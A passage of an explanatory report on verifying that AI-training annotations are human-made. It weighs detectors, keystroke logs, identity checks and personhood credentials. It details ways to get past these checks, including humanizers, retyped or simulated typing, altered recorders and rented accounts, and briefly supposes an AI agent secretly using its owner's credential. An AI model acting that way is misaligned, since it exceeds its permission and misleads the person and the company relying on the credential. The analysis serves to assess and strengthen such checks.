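0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.966) = 61%

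The certifier believed 60% before running the detector, so the pass has told her almost nothing. The same calculation for other results gives a wide range:

| Test | Miss rate | Chance that a passed text is human |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4 on 13 humanizers (company's figure) | 1.2% | 99% |
| Pangram 4, average of seven disguised collections | 5.3% | 97% |
| Pangram 3.3.2 on imitations of authors | 10% | 94% |
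| Pangram 4 on humanized peer reviews | 21.5% | 87% |
| Pangram 3.2 on humanized recent abstracts | 96.6% | 61% |

Each row assumes that everyone who uses AI disguises it in the same way. Suppose instead that only a quarter of the AI texts are humanized, with a miss rate of 96.6%, and the rest are plain chatbot text, with Pangram 4's advertised miss rate of 0.34%. The average miss rate is then 24%, and a passed text has an 86% chance of being human. Once annotators learn that their pay depends on a detector, more of them will probably use a humanizer, and the certificate will become less reliable even if the detector doesn't change.

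### Limits in theory, and the value of many texts

Some researchers have argued that detection must eventually fail. According to *ARB* (2026), *Can AI-generated text be reliably detected?*, by Sadasivan and colleagues, argues that reliable detection is difficult under realistic attacks. Their argument includes a mathematical bound on AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

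The bound depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing. For any set of possible texts, the chance that an AI's text falls in the set may differ from the chance that a person's does. TV is the largest such difference across all sets. It is 0 if people and AI are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

A detector's flagged texts are one such collection. If it flags a share f of human texts, it can therefore flag at most f + TV of AI texts. Plotting that limit for every f and taking the area underneath gives

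AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. The same reasoning limits a certifier more directly, because the share of AI texts it misses plus the share of human texts it flags must be at least 1 − TV. At this TV, a detector that missed only 10% of AI texts would have to flag at least 70% of human ones.

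The bound is correct, but it doesn't determine how large TV is for real text. A detector's failure doesn't show that TV is small either, since a better detector may exist. For example, Wang and colleagues compared 92 human passages from American government sources with humanized AI versions. Four research detectors scored between 0.65 and 0.69, about what the bound would allow if TV were 0.2. They also simply asked a general-purpose model who had produced each text, and it scored 0.86, which is possible only if TV is at least 0.48. That model wasn't ready for use, as it labeled 24% of the human passages as AI at its default setting. For undisguised chatbot text, the best detectors' error rates imply a TV close to 1.

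Chakraborty and colleagues replied to Sadasivan and colleagues in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that small differences between human and AI writing add up over many texts. This matters for annotation because one annotator may submit hundreds of items. Suppose a weak test flags 40% of human texts and 60% of AI texts, which makes it nearly worthless on a single text. Over 100 independent texts, an honest annotator would get about 40 flags and one who always submitted AI text would get about 60, each with a standard deviation of about 5. If the company uses 50 flags as the cutoff, it misjudges about one annotator in 50. Over 300 texts, with a cutoff of 150, it misjudges about one in 5,000.

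Even the Notre Dame result looks better when the detector checks many texts from the same person. Pangram 3.2 caught 3.4% of the humanized recent abstracts. At that rate, an annotator who submitted 300 humanized demonstrations would get about ten flags. An honest annotator who submitted 300 would get about two if the false-positive rate were 0.6%, and almost certainly none if it were as low as Pangram says.

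This only works if she uses AI for most of her texts. Suppose she copies one text in ten and the company uses the weak test. Over 300 texts, she would get 126 flags on average and an honest colleague would get 120, but either total typically varies by about 8 by chance. The company would need about 10,000 texts to distinguish her from an honest colleague as reliably as 100 texts would distinguish someone who always copies. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the share she copies. Even with enough texts, the company would know that she sometimes used AI but not which items to discard.

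The texts must also be independent, and an annotator's texts aren't. If one humanizer suits her subject, it may get every text past the detector, and 300 passes are then little more evidence than one. Errors against honest people can also repeat. If an annotator makes every judgement herself but always asks a chatbot to rewrite her reasons, she would be flagged repeatedly, and the company would become more confident with each new text that she hadn't done the work.

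## Recording the writing process

A detector analyzes only the finished text, so it may confuse an annotator who writes like a chatbot with one who copies from a chatbot. A process record, which logs keystrokes, pauses, pastes and revisions, easily distinguishes the two if the copier pastes the chatbot's text. The record provides weaker evidence if she retypes the chatbot's answer, and very little if she takes only the chatbot's verdict and writes the rest herself.

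### What a log contains

*Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (Crossley, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) used a typical logging program. The program ran inside a web page and recorded when the writer pressed and released each key, where the cursor was, and every change to the text, including deletions and pastes. It recorded nothing outside the page's text boxes. Some other programs also record when the writer switches to another window.

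Software then looks for patterns in these events. *IRIS* (2026) describes a tool for exploring a document's history. The tool treats a long pause before a burst of text as planning, fast typing with few pauses as putting ideas into words, and more than three deletions in a stretch as revision. It also separates changes near the point where the writer is typing from changes elsewhere in the document. Someone copying a text has no sentences to plan and little reason to revise, so her log should look different.

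### Pasting, retyping and rewording

Pasting is the easiest use of AI to spot. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, used logs of 1,447 sessions in which people wrote with suggestions from GPT-3, an older language model. They added 400 simulated sessions in which a writer pasted almost the whole text and then edited it lightly. Their classifier caught nearly all the simulated sessions and wrongly flagged one real session. It was much worse at distinguishing writers who accepted many suggestions from those who accepted few, although 93% of the characters the AI inserted stayed in the final text.

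A simpler rule, which flags any burst of more than 511 characters, caught 97% of the simulated sessions and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the real ones. That rule would be useless for the explanations NVIDIA collects, since 50 words are only about 300 characters. A labelling company would have to set its own limit or log every paste.

Retyping leaves subtler traces. Crossley and colleagues collected essays from crowd workers before ChatGPT's release, chose 500 good ones, and paid other workers to retype them word for word. Both groups therefore produced the same texts, and the wording can't explain the differences between their logs:

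| Average per essay | Composed | Retyped |
|---|---|---|
| Pause before a sentence | 12.7 s | 3.9 s |
| Total time in pauses over 2 s | 1,009 s | 508 s |
| Pauses within words (over 0.2 s) | 409 | 765 |
| Insertions into earlier text | 33 | 4 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Final text as a share of all text typed | 82% | 95% |

Retypers paused more often in the middle of words, probably because they could remember only a little of the source at a time. A classifier trained on 70% of the essays made three errors on the other 300, an error rate of 1% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 2.9%). At least one error was a composed essay whose writer had gone back to insert text no more than three times. That writer may have planned unusually well or copied from an early AI model.

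The retypers in this study had no reason to hide that they were retyping. They were also different people from the composers, so some of the gap could come from who signed up for each task.

*Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to cheating, with 34 people retyping ChatGPT's answers and 90 people rewording them. It compared their keystroke logs with logs of the same people writing answers unaided. One of its classifiers had error rates of 4% and 12% on the retyping data, and 16% and 26% on the rewording data. The paper defines the two rates inconsistently, so it is unclear which is the share of ChatGPT-assisted answers that the classifier missed. If 60% of texts are human, a text that passes the rewording test has an 83% or 87% probability of being human, depending on which definition is right.

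Even these results may overstate how useful keystrokes are. The classifier also used word length, spelling mistakes and other properties of the text, so it may partly have been recognising ChatGPT's style. When the researchers trained it on two older collections with no AI text and tested it on the ChatGPT data, it put nearly everything in one class, with error rates of 95% for one class and 1% for the other. A labelling company would therefore need examples of honest and copied work from its own tasks.

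The language-learning company Duolingo has such examples from its remote English test. Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, trained classifiers on 12,000 answers that test takers had copied and 126,000 from sessions with no violations. Models that used the order of the keystrokes generally did better than those that used only totals and averages. But Duolingo had caught all of these copiers using video and AI detection, so accuracy on this collection may be a poor guide to how well the models would detect more careful copiers.

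Short texts are a problem here too. Duolingo excluded answers under 100 characters, Mehta and colleagues analysed up to 1,000 keystrokes at a time, and Crossley and colleagues used essays averaging 365 words. An annotator who writes two sentences has few chances to pause, delete or go back. Pooling her logs would have the same drawback as pooling her texts.

### From keystrokes to a certificate

A log is useful to a third party only if they can trust that nobody edited it afterwards. Two draft specifications address this. *Proof of Process* (2026) is a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. It is not an adopted standard, and was due to expire on 15 August 2026. *CPoP Protocol* (2026) comes from LF Decentralized Trust Labs, which hosts experimental projects at the Linux Foundation.

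The CPoP design uses a chain of checkpoints, and a simplified version shows how that works. While an annotator types, a program on her computer logs each event. Every minute or so, it makes a checkpoint by computing a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one comma of the data:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Dᵢ ‖ Eᵢ ‖ tᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, Dᵢ is the current draft, Eᵢ is the list of events since the last checkpoint, tᵢ is the time, and ‖ joins the data end to end. Each code depends on the one before it, so if the annotator later deletes a paste event from the third minute, h₃ and every code after it change.

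When the writer finishes, the program sends the last code in the chain to a server, which signs it with a secret key. A reader who has the log and the drafts recomputes the chain, checks that it ends in the signed code, and uses the server's public key to check the signature. The reader also compares the last draft with the text the writer submitted.

If everything matches, the reader knows that nobody has altered the log since the server signed it, but not that the events in it happened. *Witnessd* (2026) makes the same point about signature chains in general, which show that someone committed to each draft but not that anyone typed it. In this simple version, the annotator could invent an entire afternoon of writing, compute all the codes in a second, and then send the last one.

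The server can prevent that by signing each checkpoint as it arrives. CPoP has another defence, a calculation whose steps must run one after another, so forging a three-hour log should take about three hours of computing. It also ties the timing between keystrokes into the chain. According to the specification, this "imposes quantifiable cost on forgery". The burden on an annotator may be small, because a computer can run the calculation overnight.

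### Version history and the Falade case

Most writers already have a simpler record in the version history kept by Google Docs, or by Word with AutoSave on. Illingworth (2026), in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, considers this the strongest evidence a writer can have, because nobody can produce three weeks of dated edits after an accusation arrives. The dates come from Google or Microsoft, so a reader doesn't have to trust the writer's clock. But saved versions contain much less detail than a keystroke log, and someone who retypes AI text in stages will also have a plausible series of drafts.

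Grammarly Authorship, a feature of the writing assistant Grammarly, sorts a document's text by origin, such as typed, pasted or AI-generated, and produces a report that the writer can share. A writer could retype a chatbot's answer by hand, so the report is most useful for showing which AI help the writer used openly.

A 2026 dispute over a novel shows what can happen when no record of the writing process satisfies the people who need one. Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry in Dallas, had an offer of more than $2 million for two books from Minotaur, a Macmillan imprint. On 29 July his agents withdrew the first, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, as the Tunisian newspaper *La Presse* reported in allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026). AInauten's *$2m crime novel deal collapses amid questions over AI use* summarises a *Guardian* report that gives the same account. In an email quoted in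 Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026), the agents said they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved".

Falade denies using AI. Illingworth writes that neither side had a record, but according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), Falade said he had time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages. The agency said that parts of his account had changed. Nobody has publicly established that an AI wrote any of the book. The deal collapsed because the agents no longer felt able to vouch for the manuscript, and outsiders don't have the facts to judge whether a signed log would have saved the deal.

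### Retyping and simulated typing

A signed log would not stop an annotator from reading a chatbot's answer on her phone and typing it into the company's page. Every event in the log would be real. At 50 words a minute, retyping a 30-word explanation would take her only 36 seconds.

Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, argues that timing alone can't expose someone who retypes AI-written text. Condrey wrote the IETF draft and runs a company that builds writing-record systems, so has an interest in showing that simpler ones fail. The paper examines a measure earlier researchers proposed, the standard deviation of the gaps between keystrokes divided by the average gap. Human typing is irregular and averaged 0.99, while simple automated typing averaged 0.15, and a cutoff of 0.27 separated the two perfectly. But when 34 people retyped AI-written essays,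 they also averaged 0.99, and all 34 passed.

That result was nearly inevitable, because the cutoff was designed to separate people from machines and the retypers were people. Condrey also asks how well the best possible cutoff could separate composing from copying. If the measure has a bell-shaped distribution in both groups, with averages d standard deviations apart, and both groups are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

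error = Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In one experiment where people copied fixed phrases, d was 1.28, which gives an error rate of 26%. For the 34 people retyping AI essays, d was only 0.14, and the error rate is 47%, barely better than tossing a coin.

This is consistent with the 1% error rate that Crossley and colleagues found. They combined 65 measures, and many of the most useful ones concerned insertions and deletions, which Condrey's measure ignores. Their classifier is a better guide to what a full log can reveal about a careless retyper.

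A retyper who knows about the check could pause before sentences and make unnecessary changes. She could also type the chatbot's main points and write the sentences between them herself. Condrey calls for an experiment on fake revisions. Until someone runs one, nobody can say how far the 1% would rise, but it would probably rise a lot, since inserting a word and deleting it takes a few seconds.

Software can also do the typing. Condrey generated 2,000 typing sessions with timing modelled on real people's, and five classifiers trained to tell people from simple automation accepted at least 99.8% of the sessions as human. Even when the cutoff on the single measure was raised to 0.9, 44% of the most realistic forgeries still passed, and the test rejected 33% of real people.

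Mehta and colleagues found that forged keystrokes got past two of their three classifiers 93% to 97% of the time. After they retrained those two on examples of the forgeries, none got past. The third classifier rejected every forgery even before this, but it made many errors on ordinary typing. The researchers caution that this success applies only to their own method of forging. A company can therefore expect to catch forgeries like those it has seen, but a new kind may get through until somebody notices it.

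### Altering the recorder, or getting help before typing

An annotator who can change the program that records her keystrokes doesn't need to forge them. The program runs on her own computer, so an altered version could leave out a paste or report events that never happened. The hash chain would then protect a false log, and the server would sign it.

Trusted hardware makes logs harder to forge. Many computers contain a security chip that can sign a statement about which software is running, so a server could refuse logs from an altered program. Condrey thinks time stamps sealed by such a chip could defeat forged timing, but not retyping. The chip also cannot detect whether keystrokes come from a person or from a device plugged in as a keyboard. Niu and colleagues describe organised helpers who complete other people's tests through remote-control software or hidden peripherals.

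Even an accurate recording doesn't show what happened before the typing began. An annotator who takes a chatbot's verdict and then explains it in her own words will pause, rephrase and correct herself like any other writer. The log would be good evidence that she chose the words, but not that she made the judgement. The people in Mehta and colleagues' rewording test had an AI's full answer to work from, so a classifier would probably do worse here than the results of that test suggest.

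### Supervision and follow-up questions

A company can restrict what an annotator does as well as record it. A locked-down browser blocks other windows and pasting, and can stop software from simulating keystrokes, but it can't stop the annotator from using a phone. Duolingo adds video, screen sharing, and review by people and AI. The 12,000 copied answers it confirmed came from less than seven months of 2024, so remote supervision catches many people but evidently doesn't deter everyone.

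Of the arrangements here, only a supervised room with company computers and no phones deals with all four problems: retyping, simulated typing, an altered recorder and an AI's advice. It still depends on the supervisors. An annotator could also memorise a chatbot's general views beforehand, though she couldn't easily get its verdict on a pair of answers she had never seen.

Supervision need not be prohibitively expensive. If a supervisor who costs $30 an hour watches ten annotators, and each completes six comparisons an hour, supervision adds 50 cents to the price of each comparison. Lambert puts the price of human feedback at one to ten dollars or more. Rent and travel would add to the cost, and the company would lose annotators who live far away or can only work from home. It could instead supervise a small random sample of the work and measure how the unsupervised work differs from it.

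A cheaper check is to ask writers follow-up questions. Condrey suggests interrupting them to ask, for instance, why they chose an example, on the theory that someone who has merely copied will answer slowly or incoherently. An annotator could be asked on a video call why she thought the second answer's error mattered more than the first's. But these questions test whether she understands the reasons, not whether she came up with them. If she read the chatbot's reasons carefully and agreed with them, she can explain them, and if she answers by text, the chatbot can write those answers too. An honest annotator on her fortieth pair of the day may also have forgotten why she preferred one answer.

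### What recording costs annotators

Keystroke logs record deleted sentences, working speed and every break, which an employer could use for purposes other than certification. Typing rhythm can also identify people. Mehta and colleagues cite research in which 100 keystrokes were enough to identify one person among 1,000. EU data-protection law treats such patterns as biometric data when a company uses them to identify someone. It generally requires a specific legal ground for that use, such as explicit consent, which means little if an annotator would lose her contract by refusing.

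A company can reduce the intrusion by collecting less. Duolingo's copying detector replaces each key's identity with a broad category, such as input or deletion. Davalos and Zhang note that their measures work on logs that record no content and update as rarely as every 45 seconds. Such logs can show a large paste but would lose much of the detail that exposes retyping.

Recording the writing process also burdens some writers more than others. People who dictate because typing hurts, or who draft in another program with better spelling support, will produce text in sudden blocks, which can look like pasting. People writing in a second language, as many annotators do, pause in different places from native speakers. Davalos and Zhang want anyone using such logs to measure false positives for different groups first, tell writers what the software records, and show them the same timeline that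 the reviewer has. They would let reviewers use a flag to start a conversation but never to settle an accusation. Kumar, who worked on the study with Mehta, likewise told Bucknell University that the method isn't ready to decide misconduct cases by itself.

Certification makes that advice harder to follow, because an annotator who dictates may have no log to prove her authorship even though she has done nothing suspicious. A company could let her record the dictation, or answer questions on a call, at the same rate of pay. If it accepts only typing logs, it will exclude her for the way she works, even if she has never used a chatbot.

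## Identity checks, personhood credentials and human-made labels

A certifier who can't tell who wrote a text from the text itself or a typing log can ask the writer to vouch for it, or check who submitted it. These checks are cheap and work on text of any length, and even on a rating with no text. But a real person can pass them all and still submit a chatbot's work. The checks help mainly by limiting how many accounts one cheat can run and by giving each account holder something to lose.

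| Method | What it attests | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | "I wrote this" | The signer's word |
| Identity check | This named person opened the account | A document, often matched to a face |
| Personhood credential | A real and distinct person submitted this | An issuer's check, plus cryptography |
| Signed provenance record | The holder of this key signed this file | Cryptography |

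The declaration is the only method that addresses who wrote the words, and it has the weakest evidence behind it. The other methods provide evidence of who submitted the work.

### The Human Authored mark

The Authors Guild's Human Authored mark, which allows only a trivial amount of AI text, combines a declaration with an identity check. Authors who aren't members prove their identity through Veriff, an online verification company, and pay $10 a title. Members pay nothing, because the Guild checks them when they join. Every author signs a licence for each book, promising that it meets the Guild's definition, and receives a registration number that anyone can look up in a database. Registering more than ten titles a year requires special permission. By March 2026, when the Guild opened the scheme to non-members, over 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub.

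Authors may use AI to correct individual words, compile the index or suggest a title, but not to rewrite whole sentences. The Authors Guild tightened its guidance during 2026. In March it said that outlining with AI didn't disqualify a book, but it now allows only very general outlining, according to its current FAQ. An author who had a chatbot draft a detailed outline in April could have registered her book in good faith, and it would carry the same mark as one registered today.

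The Guild does not scan the book, so the scheme depends on penalties. An author who knowingly registers AI text breaches the contract, infringes the trademark and may be liable for consumer fraud. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* points out that the licence also lets the Guild require the author to notify distributors and customers.

Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing industry and has a marketing partnership with the Guild, argues that "certification without some kind of independent verification is not meaningful". She worries less about scammers than about established authors who hide their AI use or think it doesn't count. After talking to small presses that use the detector Pangram, she suspects that a quarter to a half of new nonfiction contains some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. She knows of no study showing that certified books sell better.

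Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, replied that most authors are honest and that few would risk being liable for hundreds of thousands of dollars for an optional mark. Trademark owners commonly enforce their standards through contracts instead of tests, and publishers already rely on authors' signed promises that their work is original.

Rasenberger's argument holds for an author who knows she is lying, but not for one who sincerely thinks her use of AI was trivial. The threat of a lawsuit also depends on proof. The Guild declines to scan books because it knows of no truly reliable test, so it would need drafts, chat records or a witness. Rasenberger says any lawsuit costs at least six figures. The Guild is probably too pessimistic about detectors when the text is long and undisguised, since the best ones now make very few errors on such text. A scan would catch careless authors,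 and the Guild could let wrongly flagged authors appeal.

### Badges on trust and badges with an audit

Writer Beware calls honour-system marks inherently deceptive, because readers will assume that somebody checked the book. Literary Hub's report lends this some support, since Literary Hub told readers that authors "submit their work for third party verification", although Veriff checks only the author's identity.

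AI developers can buy text on much the same basis. Created by Humans, a platform that licenses books to AI companies, verifies each author's identity and has the author tick a box stating that no AI was used to create the text, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). The platform promises its customers that people created everything it licenses. That promise is fairly safe for books published before ChatGPT, but for newer books the developer has only the author's word. The experiment with crowd workers described earlier gives a reason for caution, because a direct request not to use AI reduced admitted use far more than estimated use.

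Other schemes examine the work. Verify My Writing runs a text through Pangram and offers a "Certified Human Written" seal if the text scores at least 95 out of 100 for human writing. The scan costs up to $90 and the certificates another $10. ProudlyHuman verifies an applicant's email address and phone number, takes a declaration, and combines the results of several detectors. A human reviews unclear cases. The Reuters Institute reports that ProudlyHuman also compares the published version with the one it checked.

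A buyer can't easily tell from a label whether anyone checked the work. The No AI Movement offers both a free declaration and a paid, audited certificate. The Authenticity Initiative charges authors $50 a year for a seal based on a pledge. Authortegrity, now on hold, planned to check identities, publishing histories and early drafts, but would have called a book human-authored if people had written half of it.

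An audited label also has the same weakness as its detector against disguised AI text. A numerical score may help someone cheat, because they can revise the text and scan it again until it passes. ProudlyHuman makes this harder by telling applicants only whether they passed.

### Rented and sold accounts

An online identity check costs around $2 a person, by Rasenberger's estimate, but such checks have become easier to fool. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, warn that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a matching driver's licence, and that criminals can buy photos of people holding up their passports. More simply, a genuine account holder at a labelling company can pass the check and then let someone else use the account.

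AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. Some owners of American or European accounts hire a "tasker", usually in the Global South, to do the work, and the two split the wage. The investigators followed one Facebook advertisement to a WhatsApp group called "Remotask Accounts", after Remotasks, an annotation business owned by Scale AI. They found no sign that the company was connected to the group.

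Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to AI training accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content, but sellers kept offering supposedly verified accounts on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram. The main labelling companies ban resale and say they have safeguards against it. The number of groups doesn't show how many accounts are sold, and some of the accounts on offer are fake. But the same trade is large in other gig work. Tech Transparency Project's *For Sale on Facebook* identified 80 groups, with more than 800,000 members in total, that dealt in driver accounts for Uber, DoorDash and similar apps.

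A tasker working on a rented account may still judge every answer carefully without using a chatbot, in which case only the name on the record is wrong. That matters to a developer who wanted the opinions of people in Germany and got those of someone elsewhere. Renting also weakens every other check, because the company's style profile, typing records and contract all concern the account's owner. If the tasker does use a chatbot, the company may punish the owner, who never saw the task.

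### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, and it need not reveal who that person is. In the design Adler and colleagues describe, a person enrols once with an issuer, such as a government or a company, and can then use the credential on many websites.

At enrolment, the issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who hasn't already received a credential from it. It can use an existing identity document, a biometric measurement such as an iris scan, or vouching by people it already trusts. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists but weaker evidence that she is enrolling for the first time, since a different group of friends could vouch for her each time.

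The applicant's device then creates a pair of keys. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones, and the private key stays on the device. When a website asks for proof, the device uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that she holds a private key matching some public key on the list, but not which public key is hers.

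That alone wouldn't stop her from opening 50 accounts, because each proof would look like a new person's. So the device also computes a number called a nullifier from the private key and the website's name. In a simple version,

N = H(s ‖ website)

where s is the private key and H, as in the typing logs, hashes the joined data. The device proves that it computed N correctly. If she returns to the same website, N is the same, and the website can refuse a second account. On another website N is completely different, so the two sites can't match their records, and neither can work backwards from N to s.

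A personhood credential has to meet two requirements. First, an issuer may give each person only one credential, and must limit theft and transfer by making credentials expire or by rechecking who holds them. Second, the credential must be unlinkable, which means that nobody can use it to trace a person's activity from one website to another, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records. Adler and colleagues prefer several competing issuers. If a website accepted credentials from five issuers, one person could open five accounts there, far fewer than the thousands an operator can open with email addresses.

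An issuer can protect privacy by keeping no record of which key belongs to whom, but then it can't easily cancel the key of someone who loses her phone or sells her credential. A short expiry date limits the damage but requires more frequent checks.

Adler and colleagues also expect "authentication farms" if people can lend their credentials secretly, much as bot operators already pay workers a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles that websites use to exclude bots. A dishonest issuer could add keys for people who don't exist, and unlinkability would make those keys harder to notice. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. A system based on official identity documents would exclude the roughly 850 million people who have none.

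A labelling company already needs to know whom it is paying, so it gains little from the anonymity that personhood credentials offer. The credentials suit public rating sites better, since these sites need to know that each voter is a different person but don't need voters' names.

### World ID in 2026

The largest system of this kind is World ID, from a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. (Adler and Hitzig were both affiliated with OpenAI when they wrote their paper, which endorses no particular system.) A device called an Orb photographs a person's irises and creates an encrypted record. To prove later that she is human, she uses her phone's camera and an app that checks her against that record (Nusca 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*).

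By July 2026 Orbs had verified more than 18 million people, according to Eightco (2026), an investor in World. That is about 0.2% of the world's population. They are unevenly spread, with only about 1.1 million in North America, according to a count cited in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). People in more than 150 countries can now download the app, but they still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human, as EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes. A labelling company that required World ID today would exclude most of the people it might hire.

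World's announced partners are mostly in other businesses. The dating app Tinder uses World ID to show that a real person is behind a profile. In October 2026 the video-call service Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital, adopted it to keep out bots and faked video. Zoom's badge shows that a participant is human and is who she claims to be. This goes further than a pure personhood credential, but she could still read a chatbot's answers aloud.

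Developers can also make an AI agent wait until a verified human approves its next step. In a Business Wire announcement, World calls the result a "provable record that a human was in the loop when it mattered most". The record is good evidence that a verified person responded, but they could have approved the step without reading it.

World also illustrates the worry about issuers. It has offered a cryptocurrency token to people who agree to a scan, and Spain and Hong Kong had banned its operations by June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The company says it stores no personal or biometric data. Regulators elsewhere have investigated it, and it has sometimes faced fines or demands to delete data (IAPP, 2025). In July 2026 its foundation raised $52 million by selling more of the token (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). An issuer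 whose token may gain value as enrolment grows has a financial reason to enrol people quickly, and users have to trust that it still checks each person properly.

### What a signature can show about text

Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attach signed information to a file, which can include who made the file, when, on what device and with what edits. Anyone can check that the file and the information haven't changed since they were signed. Recent Google Pixel phones sign every photo they take, and news organisations such as the BBC can sign what they publish.

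A valid signature doesn't make the signed information true. The Reuters Institute points out that someone could photograph an AI-generated image with a signing camera, and the credential would correctly state that a camera took the picture.

The same problem is worse for text. A camera records light from something in front of it, but no device can record whether a sentence began in the writer's head or on a chatbot's screen. The closest equivalent is a keystroke log, which a writer can defeat by retyping a chatbot's output, much as photographing a screen defeats the camera. Adler and colleagues suggest adding a personhood credential to a file's signature, and think this could be strong evidence that a person was involved in creating the content. But it would be strong evidence only that a person signed the content, which takes a second and can be done without writing any of it.

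Signatures are also easy to remove, because copying the words into a new document leaves the attached information behind. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of who wrote a text.

Signatures are still useful for tracking data between companies. Suppose each annotator signs her explanation, and the labelling company passes the signature on to the developer. The developer can then confirm that nobody at the labelling company rewrote the explanation with a chatbot. If an account later turns out to be fraudulent, the developer can find and remove everything signed with that account's key.

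### Making a lie expensive

The annotator in the opening case could satisfy all these methods, because she has a passport, an iris and a signing key, and she can tick a box. Adler and colleagues accept this limit, noting that someone could give an AI the one dating account their credential allows, and that the website would have difficulty detecting this.

Their defence is that she could do so only once. Without credentials, an operator can run 1,000 annotation accounts from one computer. If the company requires them, the operator must find 1,000 people willing to lend theirs, any of whom might reveal the scheme. The company can also cap each account at what a person could plausibly do. At six comparisons an hour, the cap would be 48 for an eight-hour day, so an AI working under her name could not use its speed to submit more.

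Credentials and identity checks also make penalties harder to escape. Let G be what an annotator gains by copying one rating, a the chance that the company audits it, d the chance that an audit exposes a copied rating, and P what she loses if caught. Copying pays only if

G > a × d × P

Suppose, using invented numbers, that copying saves her time worth $2 per comparison. The company audits one comparison in 100, for instance by calling her to discuss it, and an audit exposes copying half the time. If she is caught, she loses a contract worth $3,000 in future earnings. Each copied rating then costs her 0.01 × 0.5 × $3,000, or $15 on average, so she would do better to work honestly. But if she can replace a banned account for $50, the expected cost is only 25 cents, and she gains by copying. The trade in accounts therefore weakens the penalty, as well as making the name on the record less reliable.

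Audits can also wrongly fail honest annotators. With 1,000 comparisons a month, each annotator faces about ten audits. If each audit wrongly fails an honest annotator 1% of the time, and one failure ends her contract, almost 10% of honest annotators would lose their jobs every month. If the company instead waited for two failures in a month before acting, and the errors were independent, that figure would fall to about 0.4%, and the company would still catch 99% of people who copied everything. Someone who copied one rating in ten would fail twice in only about 11% of months, but she would still lose about $340 a month on average, more than the $200 she would save by copying.

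The same reasoning shows how likely the Authors Guild's penalties must be to deter false registration. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a false mark brings an author $500 in extra sales and that losing a lawsuit costs her $200,000. She is better off being honest if her chance of losing such a case is above one in 400. If 500 authors had registered falsely, the Guild would need to win only two cases to exceed that rate. This supports Rasenberger, but only if courts award such sums, and a court might award much less over a book that earned an extra $500.

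When an AI agent acts under a person's name, the agent may have no earnings to lose, but the credential's owner could be suspended, which gives her a reason to supervise it. If the agent uses a credential stored on her computer without telling her, the threat of suspension can't influence her, and the company would be punishing someone who didn't know there was anything to stop. Requiring a new face check before important submissions would make this secret use harder, but it would also interrupt every honest annotator.

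## Testing ratings that contain no text

For much preference data, the annotator only clicks on answer A, answer B or a point on a scale, so there is no text to analyze with detectors or stylometry and no typing to log. A company can still study an annotator's choices across many questions, and how she made them. Her choices can show whether her ratings add anything to what an AI would have given, but not that a person made them.

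### Why the usual checks fail

Companies have long mixed questions with known answers into the work to catch careless workers. This is harder with preferences, because people can reasonably disagree. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that such a question needs a near-certain answer and must look like the other questions. They used a reward model to find suitable pairs. On Prolific, these pairs revealed annotators' behaviour better than a traditional check that instructs people to pick a particular option.

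But the careless annotator in their model clicks partly at random. An annotator who copies a chatbot would probably pass, because a pair that is easy for a reward model is usually easy for a chatbot too. Westwood's program nearly always passed attention checks, and *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) found that these checks don't stop even small open models.

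AI users sometimes fail such checks even when chatbots can pass them. Xu and Malkin confirmed that three commercial chatbots could answer their multiple-choice comprehension question, but only 67% of suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of other participants. Xu and Malkin suspect that the lower-scoring group used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. A known-answer question can therefore catch someone who uses AI only for writing, but is unlikely to catch someone who also copies the chatbot's choices.

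A company could instead look for pairs where experts agree on one answer and chatbots choose the other. Raters who copy a chatbot would fail on those pairs, but the company would have to check the pairs again whenever a new model came out.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking whether an annotator's answers are consistent with one another, because comparing them with an expert's works poorly when honest people have different preferences. They too assume that a careless annotator flips a coin. A chatbot's answers are much more consistent than coin flips, so copying them could make an annotator look more careful.

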